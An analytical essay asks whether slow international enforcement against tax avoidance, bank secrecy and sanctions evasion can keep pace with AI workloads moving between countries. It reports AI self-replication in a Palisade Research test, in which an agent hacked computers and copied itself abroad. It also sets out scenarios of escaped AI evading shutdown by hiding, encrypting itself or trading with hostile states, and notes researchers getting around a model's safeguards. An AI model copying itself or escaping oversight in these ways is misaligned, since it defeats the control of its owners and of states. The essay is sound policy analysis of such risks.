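# Slow international enforcement and fast relocation of AI workloads

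## What is the argument from multinational firms, and where does speed enter it?

A multinational firm is a group of companies under common ownership that does business in several countries. Each company is a separate legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Its legal home is the country or state where its founders registered it, which need not be where it operates. A group can register its parent company in one country, earn its money from customers in a second and keep its managers in a third. The first country's law then determines who may own and run the parent company and what its owners must disclose. The other two countries have power over the sales and people inside their borders, and usually don't regulate the rest.

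A company can be incorporated in one country and do all its business in another. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register the branch of a British company that did no business in Britain and meant to do all of it in Denmark, even though this avoided a stricter Danish rule on start-up capital. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, takes the ruling to mean that a business in the European Union can incorporate in any member state and avoid the company law of the place where it trades.

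Jurisdiction shopping means choosing the country whose laws suit one best, whether one moves there in fact or only on paper. With enough layers of ownership, the arrangement becomes hard for anyone to follow. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, gives the example of a trust in Liechtenstein that owns a company in Jersey, which controls several more in the Cayman Islands. Those companies own a yacht in Sardinia with a Panamanian title and an apartment in Miami, all for the benefit of one oligarch.

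Multinational firms have used differences between countries' laws, and states have partly caught up with them. International treaties are now closing some of the tax loopholes that Ireland, the Netherlands and a few Caribbean islands used to offer, according to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*. This corporate precedent may reassure people who worry about AI systems escaping national control, since it suggests that states can cope, if imperfectly, with powerful organizations that move between countries.

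### What it takes to move an AI system

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and each running instance is called a copy. Suitable hardware means accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Operators of large models keep many accelerators in data centers, which are buildings with a heavy supply of power and cooling. A workload is the whole running job, made up of the model and the software and data it needs.

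An operator relocates a workload by sending its weights and software over the network to a data center elsewhere and starting a copy there. If the goal is to leave the original location, the operator also shuts down the old copy. Nothing physical crosses a border. The relocation time is the time from the decision to move until the workload is running in the new location. The response time is the time from a harmful act or move until an authority or a company stops it, including the time it takes to notice it.

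In an authorized move, the owner of the workload relocates it or permits the relocation, as when a company shifts its AI service to a country with cheaper electricity. In an unauthorized move, neither the owner of the AI system nor the owner of the receiving hardware has agreed. Self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines, can be unauthorized in this sense. In a test by the security lab Palisade Research, an AI agent broke into weakly defended computers and left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. According to the lab's account in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, this would be a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut the agent down. In an intermediate case, the receiving side consents but the owner of the AI system does not, as when a thief runs stolen weights on his own machines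 or a government shelters a system that has escaped from a company abroad.

An AI business can spread its operations over several countries, as other multinational firms do. Nussbaum imagines a company that wants to sell election disinformation to a party in a neighboring country, although its home country forbids this use of AI. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from a firm in Ireland, on training data bought in a country with weak privacy law, in a data center leased in Brazil, and sends the profits through a shell company in Guernsey. Every move is authorized, and none has to be fast. This is ordinary jurisdiction shopping for an AI product, so the corporate precedent applies fairly directly. Speed matters only if the workload can leave Brazil as soon as Brazilian authorities start looking into it.

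### The argument and the reply

Set out in steps, the argument that the corporate precedent offers little comfort runs as follows.

1. Multinational firms escaped national rules by placing their registration, their profits or their operations where the law suited them.
2. States caught up with them in part.
3. Catching up took years, and in some fields decades.
4. An AI workload can move to another country in minutes.
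5. So the partial success that states had with firms may not carry over to AI systems.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that states succeeded against firms because firms were slow. If states succeeded for another reason, for example because firms always left behind something a state could act against, then a faster opponent is a problem only if it leaves less behind.

The opposing argument starts from the hardware.

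1. A copy of an AI model does nothing without accelerators, electricity and a building to house them.
2. The hardware that can run the most capable models in large numbers sits in a limited number of big, recognizable sites, and new sites take a long time to build.
3. Each site stands on some state's territory, and that state can seize it, cut its power or give orders to its operator.
4. A workload that leaves one state's reach therefore arrives within another's, and the amount of AI that can run beyond all control grows only as fast as somebody can supply hardware for it.
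5. So the race that matters is between institutions and construction, which are both slow, and the experience with firms remains a fair guide.

One version of this reply is the "resource constraint thesis" in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). Whatever goals AI agents have, the article argues, they need resources to act, above all computing power. It proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own, with the owners publicly identified. Courts could then confiscate whatever the A-corp holds. This would work for agents that keep their computing power under a registered name. An agent on a hijacked machine has no legal title to it that a court could seize, so the proposal does much more against authorized moves than against unauthorized ones.

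The researcher Carl Shulman discussed the claim about large, recognizable sites in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 podcast interview with Patel. Patel asked whether a very large model could hide on a single gaming GPU. Shulman answered that storing the weights is easy, since disks are cheap, but running them is hard. The weights of his hypothetical 80-terabyte model would alone fill the memory of 500 to 1,000 of the leading accelerators of the time, which had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory each. He thought server farms of this kind would be easy to identify and vulnerable, especially early on. He also granted that distillation, training a small model to reproduce much of what a large one can do, would weaken the constraint. The reach of the hardware argument therefore depends on how good a model has to be before its escape matters. Smaller models can already do part of what escape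 requires, since one that copied itself in the Palisade Research experiment ran on a single accelerator.

The reply also assumes that the state hosting the hardware wants to act. Shipping gives some reason to doubt this. Cargo ships are enormous and easy to track, yet, as Nussbaum points out, a disproportionate share of the world's ships sail under the flags of Panama, Liberia and a few other small countries, whose lighter rules attract owners and whose governments profit from the business. He infers that digital assets will be even harder to constrain. The example more strongly supports the claim that being able to find an asset does not help much when the state in charge of it prefers the income. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to use their AI rules to promote national interests, and sees pressure toward common rules mainly within clubs of countries with similar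 rules. Countries outside such a club would be free to accept what its members exclude.

### Three kinds of relocation

Much of the disagreement comes from using "move" for different things. LoPucki distinguishes three kinds of move in his study of algorithmic entities, by which he means companies controlled by software with no human in charge. Such an entity can change its place of registration, transfer its algorithm electronically, and shift its physical assets and operations.

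Companies could quickly change their legal home on paper long before AI became a concern. Many large American firms have their legal home in Delaware, where the Division of Corporations keeps the company register. It completes a filing within two hours of receipt for an extra $500, or within one hour for $1,000. Its fee schedule lists $234 for converting a Delaware corporation into a company of another state or country, plus $200 for same-day service. LoPucki describes four legal routes for changing a legal home (a sale of assets to a new company, a merger, a conversion, and a form of double registration), and none requires moving any assets. He surveyed the law of eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies both enter and leave by at least one route, while Japan and China offered none. Double registration lets a foreign company exist under both Delaware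 law and its original law, so it can drop either one if a government turns hostile.

The filing is the last step of a longer process. Shareholders have to approve a move out of Delaware, although Inference Magazine reports that since 2022 this has required only a simple majority instead of a unanimous vote, and that Tesla and SpaceX have since moved their registration to Texas. A sale of assets can also bring tax bills and delay. Even so, companies have long been able to move faster than states can respond. If a state needs five years to close a loophole, a one-hour filing is already about 44,000 times faster, and cutting the hour to a minute would make no practical difference.

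States could tolerate this because companies moved their registration but kept their business in the country. LoPucki notes that a government can still seize any assets and operations that remain on its territory and can make compliance a condition of doing business there. Governments have used these powers less than they could, and mostly defer to the company law of the place of registration. But they don't have to act while the company is moving, and a firm can escape these powers only by giving up its plant and customers in the country.

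A running workload, by contrast, is itself the operation, or a large part of it, and it can move over a network. LoPucki writes that algorithms cross borders as easily as a program can be downloaded, and that a capable one could keep backups in several countries and encrypt itself to avoid detection. He assumes for the sake of his argument that governments could not control algorithms directly, but he leaves that open as a technical question outside his subject. If algorithms move as easily as he says, AI differs from the corporate precedent because its operations can relocate about as fast as paperwork.

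Moving or building hardware is slower than moving a workload, because somebody has to ship the accelerators, install them and connect them to enough power. The reply from infrastructure is strongest here, and much weaker when a workload moves between two existing data centers with spare capacity. The argument from speed rests on the minutes it takes to move a workload, and the reply rests on the years it takes to build a data center, so both can be correct. Which one matters more depends on how much usable hardware is already available in places the pursuing state cannot reach.

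### The comparison in print

An essay in Inference Magazine comes closest to stating the argument in the form given above. It says that firms can choose their legal home freely but remain tied to places by their headquarters, managers and shareholders and by their need to do business in major markets. As AI agents take over more of the work, a larger share of a firm's "labour" can "hop between datacentres". The essay is about economic competition, chiefly whether Europe will attract the new activity, and the moves it discusses are authorized. It predicts that firms will choose locations by the supply of computing power for running models, the regulatory climate and the price of electricity. Computing supply and electricity prices are matters of infrastructure, so the essay also gives some support to the other side.

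Nussbaum compares illicit AI to illicit finance. He argues that both move at roughly the speed of electrons, involve assets that are hard to find or seize across borders, and benefit from rules that change much more slowly than technology does. He recommends anti-money-laundering tools, such as making large private companies responsible for policing their customers, but warns that these tools may not work very well. The offenders he considers are all human owners and entrepreneurs.

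Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares AI populations with human organizations by size. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. He concedes that humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, so in his scenario the AI systems acquire property that is safe from shutdown, for instance through human allies who rent servers for them. Such a base might eventually become too dangerous to attack, as many small countries are today. It would be safe because it was hidden and strong, and the essay makes no argument from the speed of relocation.

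In his interview with Patel, Shulman draws a comparison with the conquistadors, small bands with better weapons who overthrew empires by winning local allies. Patel added the British East India Company, which sided with one Indian kingdom against another. The Company was a multinational firm, but the comparison concerns conquest rather than evading regulators. Shulman suggested that an escaped AI system might offer its technology to countries that lag behind, such as North Korea, in exchange for server farms and workers. The system would then be running on its host's hardware with its host's consent, so another state could not end the arrangement simply by responding faster. He thought the concentrated chip supply chain would offer protection mainly before any escape, when governments could act quickly through the few firms and facilities on which everyone else depends.

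Nussbaum and Inference Magazine both treat it as obvious that workloads can move faster than states can catch up, but neither measures how long states took to catch up with mobile money and firms, or how long a workload takes to move.

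## How long did enforcement against tax avoidance, bank secrecy and sanctions evasion take?

States took almost 26 years to move from their first joint report on tax competition to a minimum tax on multinational profits. Action against bank secrecy was faster. About nine years passed between a Swiss bank employee's guilty plea in 2008 and the first automatic exchanges of account data under a common standard, although governments had been asking tax havens to cooperate since the late 1990s. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia within days, then spent years dealing with evasion through third countries. In each case, the money or goods could move long before the new rules took effect, and some of them did.

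### Profit shifting

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, drafts many of the world's tax standards. On 22 May 1996 its ministers asked it for measures against harmful tax competition, in which countries attract investment and profits at the expense of other countries' tax revenue. The tax committee adopted its report, *Harmful Tax Competition: An Emerging Global Issue*, on 20 January 1998, according to a recommendation by the OECD's Council, so the official description of the problem took 20 months. Luxembourg and Switzerland, both large banking centers, abstained when the OECD approved the report.

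A broad plan against profit shifting by multinationals came only in 2013. Profit shifting means booking profits in a low-tax country instead of the country where the firm earns them. The OECD released a report on the subject in February, and Patton's *The OECD BEPS action plan* dates the release of the action plan to 19 July. In September the OECD and the G20 group of large economies adopted the plan's 15 points, 15 years and 8 months after the committee adopted the first report. The OECD's catalog dates the final technical reports to 5 October 2015.

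Before October 2021, governments had negotiated over how to define profits and divide them among countries, but had never agreed on a rate. On 8 October 2021, 136 countries and territories accepted a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) lists 137 by 4 November. If a group pays less than 15% in one country, the rules let another country, usually the parent company's, collect the difference. The OECD (2021) expected the rules to be in place by 2023. The first countries applied them in 2024, two years and three months after the agreement.

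Only part of those 26 years was spent working on a minimum tax. The 1998 report was mainly about tax havens and special tax regimes, and the OECD spent much of the following decade's effort getting havens to share information. Counting from the 2013 plan gives a little over ten years.

On 5 January 2026, two years after the agreement was first applied, its members, now 147, changed it by accepting a "side by side" arrangement, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026). The arrangement exempts groups with headquarters in qualifying countries from the two rules under which other countries could top up their tax. Only the United States qualified when the package came out, according to RSM, an accounting network. The exemption covers fiscal years from 1 January 2026. Other countries can still top up the tax on profits that American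 groups book within those countries' borders. According to Grant Thornton, another accounting network, the background to the deal included a proposed American law, Section 899, to impose retaliatory taxes.

The results so far are modest. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that multinationals shifted $1 trillion of profits to tax havens in 2022, or 35% of the profits they booked outside their headquarters countries. American multinationals accounted for about 40% of the total. Governments lost nearly 10% of their corporate tax revenue as a result, about the same share as when the OECD's final reports came out in 2015. The report notes that the share might have risen without the reforms. It forecasts that a 15% minimum tax would add about 9% to global corporate tax revenue if it had no exemptions, but less than 5% in the version governments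 had adopted by 2023. The lower forecast allows for a temporary exemption of American multinationals' domestic profits, but it predates the wider exemption of 2026.

### Bank secrecy

A prosecutor made the decisive push against bank secrecy. In 2000 UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, bought the American brokerage firm Paine Webber and agreed to report to the US tax authority on American clients who held American securities. The US Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009) summarizes charges that bank staff then helped clients move their assets into new accounts in the names of nominees and sham companies. In 2004 alone, Swiss bankers allegedly made about 3,800 trips to the United States to discuss such accounts.

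Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, pleaded guilty in June 2008, the first conviction after up to eight years of evasion. That month, a court in Miami allowed the tax authority to demand records on American clients it could not yet name. UBS settled eight months later, on 18 February 2009. It paid $780 million and, on an order from its Swiss regulator, immediately handed over the names of some clients. UBS stood to lose its US business, which gave the authorities the kind of leverage over a firm that LoPucki describes.

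The OECD had been urging tax havens to sign information-exchange treaties since the end of the 1990s, but most had refused. In April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12. Within five days all the havens had promised to comply, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014, *The End of Bank Secrecy*).

Agreements to share bank information usually took effect three to five quarters after they were signed. France and Switzerland, for example, amended their treaty in August 2009, and the amendment took effect in November 2010. Even then, a tax authority had to ask about a particular person and show grounds for suspicion, which was hard when the bank kept the evidence secret. The United States made 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted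 in 2008 to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Under automatic exchange, tax authorities receive account data from other countries without having to request it. Banks find out which of their customers live abroad and report the accounts to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the customers' home countries every year. The United States passed such a law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, in 2010 and put it into effect in 2014. The OECD announced its Common Reporting Standard for other countries in 2014, and the first exchanges followed in 2017 and 2018. By October 2022, more than 110 countries and territories were taking part, through over 4,900 bilateral links.

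The volume of data grew quickly. Tax Research UK's *Another campaign win, this time to the tune of €5 trillion* (2020) quotes OECD figures of €5 trillion in reported assets for 2018 and €10 trillion, in 84 million accounts, for 2019. These sums include money that owners had always declared and the accounts of ordinary companies, so they don't measure evasion. Alstadsæter and colleagues matched Danish reports to Danish records and advise subtracting at least 30% to estimate household wealth.

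### Sanctions on Russia

The main decisions on sanctions against Russia came quickly. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the European Union, the United States and their allies restricted exports within days. Over the rest of 2022, EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan grew steeply, and officials concluded that traders were sending part of the goods on to Russia. In December, almost ten months after the invasion, the EU appointed a special envoy, David O'Sullivan, to persuade such countries to stop this trade.

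The EU's eleventh package of sanctions, adopted on 23 June 2023, allowed it to ban the export of selected goods to an entire country that kept letting them through to Russia. The twelfth package, of 18 December 2023, required exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts with foreign buyers. Four days later, President Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury punish foreign banks for handling payments for Russia's military industry. In June 2024, the EU also required companies to do their best to keep their foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions.

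The European Commission first proposed using the EU's power to restrict exports to a whole country on 6 February 2026, more than 31 months after the EU created that power. The proposal, part of the twentieth sanctions package, would stop exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to places with a high risk of resale to Russia. The delay was partly deliberate, because the EU had designed the power as a last resort after diplomacy and sanctions on individual trading firms. But traders who know this can also judge how much time they have left before exports are restricted.

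### Where the time went

The table divides each history into stages. The boundaries are rough because governments often worked on several stages at once. The sanctions column covers only the EU's measures against detours.

| Stage | Profit shifting | Bank secrecy | EU measures against detours to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 1 year 8 months (May 1996 to January 1998) | Up to 8 years in the UBS case (2000 to June 2008) | About 10 months (February to December 2022) |
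| Agreeing | 23 years 9 months (January 1998 to October 2021) | About 15 years (late 1990s to 2014) | About 6 months (December 2022 to June 2023) |
| Legislating | 2 years 3 months (October 2021 to January 2024) | About 3 years, including data systems (2014 to 2017) | No separate stage, since EU regulations bind directly |
| Building data systems | Alongside legislation | See above | Mostly existing customs records |
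| Enforcing | Since January 2024 | Since 2017 | 2 years 7 months until the first proposal to use the new tool (June 2023 to February 2026) |
| Longest stage | Agreeing | Agreeing | Enforcing |

For taxes and bank accounts, agreement took far longer than the technical work. It still took longer when counted from a later starting date. Counted from the 2013 plan, agreement on the minimum tax took eight years, while the laws took a little over two. Counted from Birkenfeld's plea, agreement on automatic exchange took about six years, twice as long as putting it into practice. On sanctions, the EU quickly agreed which measures it could take, but then hesitated to use them.

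Agreements were slow partly because a single government could often hold up the rest. EU tax directives need the consent of every member state. Chambers' *Even closer a global minimum tax on corporations* (December 2021) warned that Cyprus, which had not joined the global agreement, could block the directive on the minimum tax. Poland and then Hungary held it up instead, and the EU adopted it only in December 2022. EU sanctions also need unanimity, and in the summer of 2025 Slovakia delayed the eighteenth package for several weeks over a dispute about Russian gas.

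Havens also gained by holding out. Johannesen and Zucman found that between 2008 and mid-2011 Cyprus signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard and its foreign deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%. The G20's threshold of 12 treaties made this worse, because a haven could meet it and still have no treaty with most countries. In 2009 almost a third of the treaties that havens signed were with other havens, which didn't help the countries losing revenue. A complete network would have needed around 11,000 treaties, but Johannesen and Zucman counted 861 new or amended ones from 2004 to mid-2011. They favor a single agreement that binds all havens at once, because evaders can move their money to havens not yet covered when treaties are signed one at a time.

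Even a willing government needs domestic laws, and banks need systems that identify customers and transmit the data. The American law took four years to go into operation after it passed, in a country with a large tax administration and the power to threaten foreign banks. Poorer countries have had more trouble. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, explain that many of them are still outside the automatic exchange because they lack the administrative capacity, cannot afford the system or do not meet its data protection standards. Countries usually have to send data in order to receive it, which excludes some countries that hold little foreign money but whose own residents hold a great deal abroad.

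Pressure from a large economy could shorten these intervals considerably. After refusing for a decade, the havens made their promises of April 2009 in five days. The same kind of pressure also weakened enforcement, when the United States obtained its exemption from the minimum tax. The long intervals in the table therefore reflect how badly governments wanted a result, and who stood in the way, more than how fast institutions can work. The two to four years that laws and data systems take even after everyone has agreed are closer to a measure of that speed.

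### Did the money come back or move on?

The treaties of 2009 offer a good test, because some havens signed with a given country and others did not. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, gave Johannesen and Zucman confidential quarterly data on bank deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The data showed, for instance, how much French residents held in Switzerland and how much Germans held in Luxembourg. The economists then estimated the equation

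log(deposits) = α + β × signed + γ + θ + ε

for each pair of countries in each quarter. The variable "signed" is 1 once the pair has a treaty and 0 before. The term γ absorbs everything permanent about the pair, such as distance or a common language, θ absorbs whatever affected all pairs in a given quarter, such as the financial crisis, and ε is the remaining error. What is left for β is the change in deposits that goes with a treaty.

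Deposits fell by about 11% compared with pairs that had no treaty (β = −0.116). Some of these deposits belonged to companies, which had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of the money, their deposits fell by about 22%. Weighted by wealth, most evaders left their deposits in place, perhaps because they thought a request for information was unlikely.

Those who did react mostly moved their money to another haven. Each additional treaty that a country signed was associated with a 1.2% rise in its residents' deposits in each haven that had no treaty with that country, and with no rise in havens that had one. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. In a recorded conversation, the wealth manager of one of the richest people in France advised her against leaving $160 million in Switzerland or bringing it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.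 The money returned to France after the press published the recordings.

The data cover only deposits, while about three quarters of the foreign wealth in Swiss banks was in shares and bonds. Almost a quarter of haven deposits were held in the name of an owner in another haven, usually a sham company, so the true owner's country was unknown. Still, the geographical pattern is hard to explain unless depositors moved their money deliberately.

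Most of the fall in deposits came two quarters or more after a treaty was signed, and a treaty took three to five quarters to enter into force. An evader could read about the treaty in a newspaper, travel to Switzerland to discuss it and still have months to spare. Being able to move as fast as software would therefore have helped him as little as it helps a company changing its registration. The evaders' advantage was having other countries to move their money to. Automatic exchange later reduced that advantage, because moving an account from one participating country to another no longer hides it from the tax authority at home.

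Denmark provides the most detailed evidence on whether that worked. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) study how taxpayers responded to the exchange. They matched all 300,000 reports on foreign accounts that the Danish authorities had received to individual records of income, wealth and bank transfers abroad, according to an earlier account in Naked Capitalism, *Evaluation of a New International Policy Instrument to Curb Offshore Tax Evasion* (2024). Taxpayers moved some of the money back to Denmark and reported more of what stayed abroad on their tax returns. Parrinello, in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, says the exchange closed up to 70% of the country's offshore tax gap, but doubts that every country will do as well.

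Results from elsewhere are mixed. Baselgia's *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* finds that in Switzerland the prospect of information exchange led 107,000 taxpayers, 2% of the total, to use an amnesty and disclose 42.3 billion francs, over 6% of the country's annual output. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries* finds that South Africans with income from foreign accounts also became more honest, though they were still "far from fully" compliant.

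A leak from a bank on the Isle of Man gives a less favorable picture. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) compares the bank's accounts with what it had to report. For 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries, the rules passed the duty to report from the bank to smaller entities. Foreign tax authorities received reports on half of the wealth that remained the bank's responsibility. Another 32% of it escaped through loopholes, and the rest appears to have gone unreported in breach of the rules. The bank's own reports covered roughly a tenth of the total (half of 19%), though the smaller entities may have reported some of the remainder. Customers with a higher risk of exposure also tended to close their accounts before reporting began. The bank is probably not typical, but it shows that much wealth can escape reporting even when nearly all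 countries participate.

Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that global tax evasion through offshore accounts has fallen to about a third of its former level. Before 2010 roughly 90% of offshore financial wealth went undeclared, and in their central scenario 27% was still untaxed in 2022. They base the 27% on data from Denmark. Danish households that made transfers to or from their own foreign accounts in two successive years must have had an account in between, yet in about 30% of these cases the foreign bank had sent no report. The researchers assume that 30% of offshore wealth goes unreported everywhere and that owners evade tax on 90% of it, as they did before the exchange of bank information began, which gives 27%. If owners evaded tax on only half of the unreported wealth, the result would be 15%.

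So the global figure is largely the Danish figure applied worldwide, and it doesn't independently confirm the Danish result. Denmark also has an unusually capable tax administration. Parrinello cites a larger gap, with havens reporting about 40% less wealth than the actual amount. But even if half of all offshore wealth were still untaxed, nearly twice the central estimate, the untaxed share would have fallen by more than 40% from its starting point of 90%.

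Most of the money has stayed abroad. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) finds that offshore wealth has been broadly stable relative to world output since 2001, including during the reforms, although many owners' home tax authorities now know about their accounts. Wealth also moved between financial centers. Switzerland's share of the world's offshore wealth fell from almost half before the financial crisis to about a fifth today, while the shares of Asian centers, the United Kingdom and the United States grew. Some of this shift reflects the growth of Asian fortunes, whose owners tend to bank nearby, rather than attempts to escape reporting.

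The United States is the most important gap in automatic exchange. It receives data from foreign banks under its own law but does not take part in the common standard, and its banks do not have to identify the people behind a company's account. Latin Americans keep about 44% of their offshore wealth there. Godar and Vergara calculate that automatic exchange could cover 76% of Latin American offshore wealth on paper, but only 44% if accounts in the United States stay secret in practice. The share of offshore wealth outside any exchange is 48% for the Middle East and North Africa, 37% for sub-Saharan Africa, and close to zero for Europe and North America.

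Other owners changed the kind of asset they held. The exchange covers financial accounts but not real estate, and Alstadsæter and colleagues cite research suggesting that owners may have converted about a quarter of formerly hidden financial wealth into property abroad. Parrinello notes that some did so before the standard came into force. The exchange also left out crypto-assets. In November 2024, ten years after the standard for bank accounts, the body that oversees the exchange agreed to work toward worldwide reporting of crypto-assets, according to the OECD's *Global Forum Annual Report 2024* (2024).

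## When have states acted across borders within days?

International enforcement can be fast. The United States froze Iraq's assets on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In June 2026, an American order led a company to withdraw two AI models from users worldwide within about five hours. These are unusual cases, chosen because they were fast, so they don't show how often states act this quickly, but they help explain what makes it possible.

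### Freezing a government's money

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council demanded a withdrawal the same day. Four days later it adopted an embargo, *Resolution 661 (1990)*, by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The embargo required every state to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to withhold funds from the Iraqi government, even under existing contracts or licenses. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states, so nobody had to negotiate or ratify a treaty. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the embargo.

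The American freeze came even sooner, on the day of the invasion. President George H. W. Bush used existing emergency powers to issue *Executive Order No. 12722* (1990), which took effect immediately. It blocked all Iraqi government property in the United States or held by American persons and companies, including their overseas branches. At Kuwait's request, Bush also blocked Kuwaiti government property, which kept the occupiers from taking it.

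Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the National Emergency* (1991) shows that the freeze took hold faster on Iraqi property that was more visible. By Sunday 5 August, officials had shut down Iraqi Airways' American operations at four locations. On 27 August they blocked a radiation detector that belonged to Iraq's atomic energy commission and was at an Ohio company for repair. On 17 September, 46 days after the freeze began, they forced a machine-tool distributor in Ohio to close. Two layers of foreign ownership had hidden the distributor's link to Iraq until investigators learned that an Iraqi state trading company in Baghdad ultimately controlled its English parent company.

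Iraqi ships kept exporting oil despite the embargo, so on 25 August, 19 days after imposing it, the Council adopted *Resolution 665 (1990)*, which called on states with warships in the area to stop and inspect shipping.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution the next day. Western governments used their own sanctions laws instead. On Saturday 26 February, the United States, the European Commission and several allies said they would act against Russia's central bank and remove some Russian banks from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. On Monday, the EU and the US banned transactions with the central bank. The bans immobilized about $300 billion, roughly half of Russia's reserves.

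A senior American official told reporters that the US had imposed the freeze before its markets opened because Russia's central bank was trying to move assets over the weekend. The central bank could give an electronic order within seconds, but it needed a foreign bank or securities depository to carry the order out, and those institutions obeyed the sanctions. The freeze did not touch the gold that Russia kept at home or its reserves in Chinese yuan. Russia had built up both over several years, and this protected more of its money than any transfer it attempted that weekend.

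Removing banks from SWIFT took longer. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, so EU regulations bind it directly. On 2 March, six days after the invasion, the EU published a regulation that cut off seven Russian banks from 12 March. The EU at first left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, partly because European countries were still paying for Russian energy. SWIFT could have disconnected the seven banks sooner, but the EU chose to give ten days' notice to allow an orderly exit.

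### Cutting off a technology supplier's customers

A government can also reach a business abroad through the suppliers that business depends on. On 6 April 2022, the US sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank. The EU had not sanctioned it at that time. American suppliers, including Microsoft, stopped serving the bank, and it lost access to email and other cloud services. A Dutch court declared it bankrupt on 22 April, 16 days after the US sanctioned it. The loss of its software was only part of the cause, because the bank had also lost business partners who feared the sanctions.

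The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft, a US company, suspended its services to Nayara, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. Microsoft's caution extended the effect of the sanctions beyond what the EU could have enforced directly, but Nayara, which could turn to a court in its own country, got the suspension reversed in about a week.

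These suppliers matter for AI because many data centers outside the United States have American operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries other than the US. American companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value is 56%. International law allows a state to regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, so the US government has a legal basis for regulating these sites through their operators.

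Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If their 48% applied to all the rest, American authorities could reach about three quarters of the world's capacity through either the territory or the operator (54% plus 48% of the remaining 46%). This calculation is rough because the two figures measure different things, the data on projects end in 2024 and are thin for China, and projects worth 36% of the total investment have no identified operator. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, because the host country may order the operator to keep the machines running.

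### The order to Anthropic

The fastest case concerns AI. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

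Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, they gave the company 90 minutes to do so, according to an Anthropic source cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models stayed online, and the Commerce Department then sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Violating the requirement could bring civil and criminal penalties.

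Anthropic then complied within hours. The monitoring site IsDown (2026) dates the company's notice of suspension to 8:50 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June (00:50 UTC on 13 June), about three and a half hours after the letter. Axios reports that users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to the models, told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions". At 11:04 p.m., little more than a day after the warning to Bessent, the software company Notion announced that it had disabled Fable 5 in its product, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

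The order applied to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. It said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available, and Notion moved its affected customers to one of them. A more selective order would have taken longer to carry out, because the company would first have had to build a system for checking nationality.

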